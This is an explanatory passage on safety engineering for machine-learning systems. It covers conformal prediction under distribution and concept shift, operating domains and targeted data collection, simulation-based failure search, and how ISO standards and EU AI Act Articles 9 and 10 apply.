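Conformal prediction gives the reject option a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one answer, the model returns a set of possible answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. If the set contains a single diagnosis, the doctor can use it. If it contains several, the model has in effect declined to choose. The usual version has four steps:

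1. Train a model in any way, then take $n$ cases with known outcomes that it has not seen (the calibration cases).
2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true outcome.
3. For a target of $1 - \alpha$, find the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, counting from the smallest and rounding up. This is the cutoff.
4. For a new case, return every outcome whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

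With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the scores, so the chance that it falls within the first 90 is 90%. This gives

$$\Pr(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set. The argument makes no assumption about the model, so it works for a deep network that nobody can read.

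The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. If half of the patients get a set with both possible outcomes, which always contains the truth, the other half could get single answers that are right only 80% of the time, and the overall rate would still be 90%. A doctor who acts only on the single answers would see a 20% error rate, twice the 10% that the target allows.

The rate can also differ between groups. In the example where the groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, the sets could contain the truth for 92% of the larger group and 52% of the smaller, which averages 90% overall. If the two groups become equal in size, the overall rate falls to 72%.

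This second problem has a remedy when the shift is a covariate shift. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that importance weights on the calibration scores restore the guarantee if the designer knows the weights, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains. The cutoff then rises until the sets cover 90% of the weighted cases. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds that the new cases must lie where there are calibration cases.

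In practice the designer has to estimate the weights. With 1,000 calibration cases, the smaller group contributes only 50 but would carry half the total weight after the change to a 50/50 mix, so the new cutoff would depend heavily on those 50 patients. The restored guarantee is still an average over both groups.

### What the guarantee loses under concept shift

Reweighting cases by their features doesn't help when the outcomes for those features change. Suppose again that 5% of asthma patients die of pneumonia with the usual intensive care and that 20% would die at home. A model that returns the single answer "survives" for every such patient is right for 95% of the calibration cases. If doctors start sending these patients home, that answer is right for only 80% of them. The patients' features haven't changed, so every importance weight is 1, and the model still refers none of them to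 a person.

Barber and colleagues proved a limit on this loss in 2023. In the simplest case, the rate can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any single event under the two. For the asthma patients this distance is 15 points, equal to the fall. The limit helps in reasoning about a shift of known size, but it cannot serve as a warning, because nobody can measure the distance without outcomes from the new situation.

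In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) studied settings where the designer has new cases but not their outcomes. Their method uses the model's own predictions in place of the missing outcomes and adds some slack to the cutoff, which in effect puts a safety reserve inside a safe-fail mechanism. Assuming that cases with the same outcome don't change too much, they proved a minimum coverage rate that depends on the model's original loss and the size of the shift.

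In experiments with small images, the method reduced the shortfall but returned larger sets. In a hospital, this would leave doctors more cases to settle, possibly when a new kind of patient has already made them busier, and a model that refers nearly every patient to them would be safe but not very useful.

Refusing to predict protects best against unfamiliar inputs. It offers little protection against a false rule about familiar inputs, because the model's confidence on them is usually high. For example, the contract rule in the IBM resignation model concerned employees who were well represented in the data.

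### Choosing where to use a model

An operating domain is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed and tested a system. For a driver assistance system, it might be motorways in daylight and good weather. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, limits any safety guarantee to operation within this domain.

Machine learning designers have mostly done the reverse, gathering as much data as they can, often data collected for another purpose, and then looking for uses. Dietterich objects that nothing ensures such data cover the operating domain, and that the usual theory guarantees accuracy only on cases from the same distribution as the training data. If the system is used mainly on kinds of cases that are rare in those data, its error can be arbitrarily large.

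He proposes choosing the domain first and collecting data to fill it:

1. Define the operating domain and divide it into scenarios, such as another car cutting in from the left.
2. Work out what could go wrong in each scenario, how badly, and how much risk people would accept.
3. Collect training data for every scenario, with more for the dangerous ones.
4. Search for places where the trained model behaves badly, collect data there and retrain.

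The aim is accuracy that doesn't depend on how often each scenario occurs. If a model errs on at most 6% of cases in every scenario, it errs on at most 6% overall, whatever the mix. Group DRO has the same aim but uses fixed data, and achieving it usually means losing some accuracy on common cases. Extra data for the rare group might lower its error without that loss.

Limiting a model's use to its domain removes the mismatch that worst-case training and refusal to predict only control, at least for differences that the scenarios describe. The domain must also cover how people use the predictions. For example, the domain of the pneumonia records included comparing hospitals' death rates but not deciding whom to send home.

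### Looking for failures between the data points

For the fourth step, Dietterich suggests comparing the model with a straight line between neighbouring training cases. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are neighbours and $f$ is the model, the engineer looks for the largest gap

$$\max_{0 \le a \le 1} \big| f(a x_1 + (1-a) x_2) - [a f(x_1) + (1-a) f(x_2)] \big|$$

Suppose the model predicts 0.4 at $x = 4$ and 0.6 at $x = 6$, but 1.2 at $x = 5$, where the straight line between the other two predictions gives 0.5. The engineer would find out the true outcome at 5, add that case to the training data, retrain and search again. A real threshold would also produce a gap, so the method uses the true outcome instead of just smoothing the curve.

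Dietterich warns that existing programs for this search may not work for large models. For a car, the search would have to vary meaningful quantities such as speeds and positions, because blending two photographs doesn't produce a realistic scene. The test would also miss a false rule that is smooth, such as the asthma rule, which has no bump between data points.

Another approach is to search a simulator for situations that make the system fail. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a 2021 program that alters how other vehicles move in recorded traffic to cause as many failures as possible. These changes raised collisions by 376%. After engineers retrained the driving system on the original and altered cases together, the collision rate fell to 17.7%. That is much higher than one would expect in normal driving, because the program had searched for dangerous situations. Dietterich leaves open how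 much further rounds of retraining would help.

Engineers also need simulation to estimate the remaining risk. One proposed limit for a lorry on a motorway is one death in 100 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours without a death. Engineers can instead simulate mostly dangerous situations and correct the result with importance weights. In one test, a system that detects runways failed in 57.2% of the situations chosen this way and in 0.6% of those chosen at random. After weighting, the estimated chance of failure was also about 0.6%.

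Planned data collection can make a model accurate in every scenario even if nobody knows how common each scenario will be in real use. Combining those accuracies into an overall risk requires knowing these frequencies, because they determine how much weight each scenario gets, and they are uncertain.

### What remains when something new appears

A person or a device has to notice when the system leaves its domain. A driver assistance system could use satellite positioning to check the road and cameras to check the light and weather, and refuse to operate if conditions are outside its domain. Such a check is a safe-fail device, and the National Academies report points out that it will make errors of its own if it relies on machine learning. To train it, engineers have to collect examples of the many ways a car can leave the domain, enough to surround the domain on all sides.

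A physical or organisational limit is often more reliable. A robot in a fenced cell can't reach a street, and a hospital group can restrict a model to the sites whose patients supplied its training data.

Even inside the domain, new things appear, such as a new disease or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. The report calls such settings open worlds and concludes that systems in them need a continuing process of detecting novelty, collecting data on it, retraining and retesting. Designers also have to assume that their data vary in all the ways that future cases will, and the report concludes that this central assumption can't be checked before deployment. The committee judges that current components fall short of the standard for safety-critical use because they give too little weight to rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all conditions.

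Dietterich concludes that design is never finished. He wants organisations to count anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone gets hurt. But some near misses leave no trace. If a car must stay 2 metres away from pedestrians and a pedestrian jumps aside just in time, the car's log shows that it kept its distance. Hospital records can mislead in the same way. If a doctor overrules a wrong low-risk prediction and the patient survives, the records contain a low-risk patient who survived, and retraining on them would confirm the error.

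Dietterich notes in his 2025 talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that general-purpose AI has no defined operating domain except in narrow applications. Designers can't collect data to cover a domain that nobody has specified.

### Standards and the EU AI Act

Safety standards for physical products already rank the available strategies. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, and ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, both put inherently safe design first. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers risk management for high-risk systems, follows a similar order:

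| Preference | ISO 12100 (machinery) | ISO 14971 (medical devices) | AI Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Inherently safe design | Inherently safe design and manufacture | Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible |
| Second | Guards and other protective measures | Protective measures in the device or its manufacture | Mitigate and control the risks that remain |
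| Third | Information for users | Safety information and, where appropriate, training | Information and, where appropriate, training for those who deploy the system |

The first row covers more than Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition does. ISO 12100 counts a measure as inherently safe design if it reduces a risk by changing the machine itself rather than adding guards or protective devices, even if the hazard remains. Article 9 also puts eliminating and reducing risks on the same level. So a company could argue that Group DRO belongs in the first row, even though it leaves unwanted rules in the model. A reject option fits the second row, and a written warning about the operating domain fits the third.

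Standards for software fit learned models less well. In their taxonomy of machine learning safety, Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of functional safety in cars, which found that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to learned models. A newer car standard, ISO 21448, is more relevant to distribution shift. According to the National Academies report, it covers risks that arise when a system works as intended but meets situations beyond its capabilities.

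Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and to take account of the place and setting in which people will use it. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people and state their assumptions about what the data measure. Together, these duties are fairly close to defining an operating domain and collecting data to match.

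The two articles don't go as far as Dietterich's proposal. A perfectly representative sample would contain 95% of one group and 5% of the other, and ordinary training on it would still select model A. Dietterich would deliberately collect more of the smaller group until the model was accurate on both. The pneumonia records might also have passed, because they represented American hospital patients well. The duty to state assumptions would have been the most likely to expose the asthma problem, if someone had written down that the recorded deaths occurred under hospital treatment. Neither article requires readable models or causal features.

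These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers.
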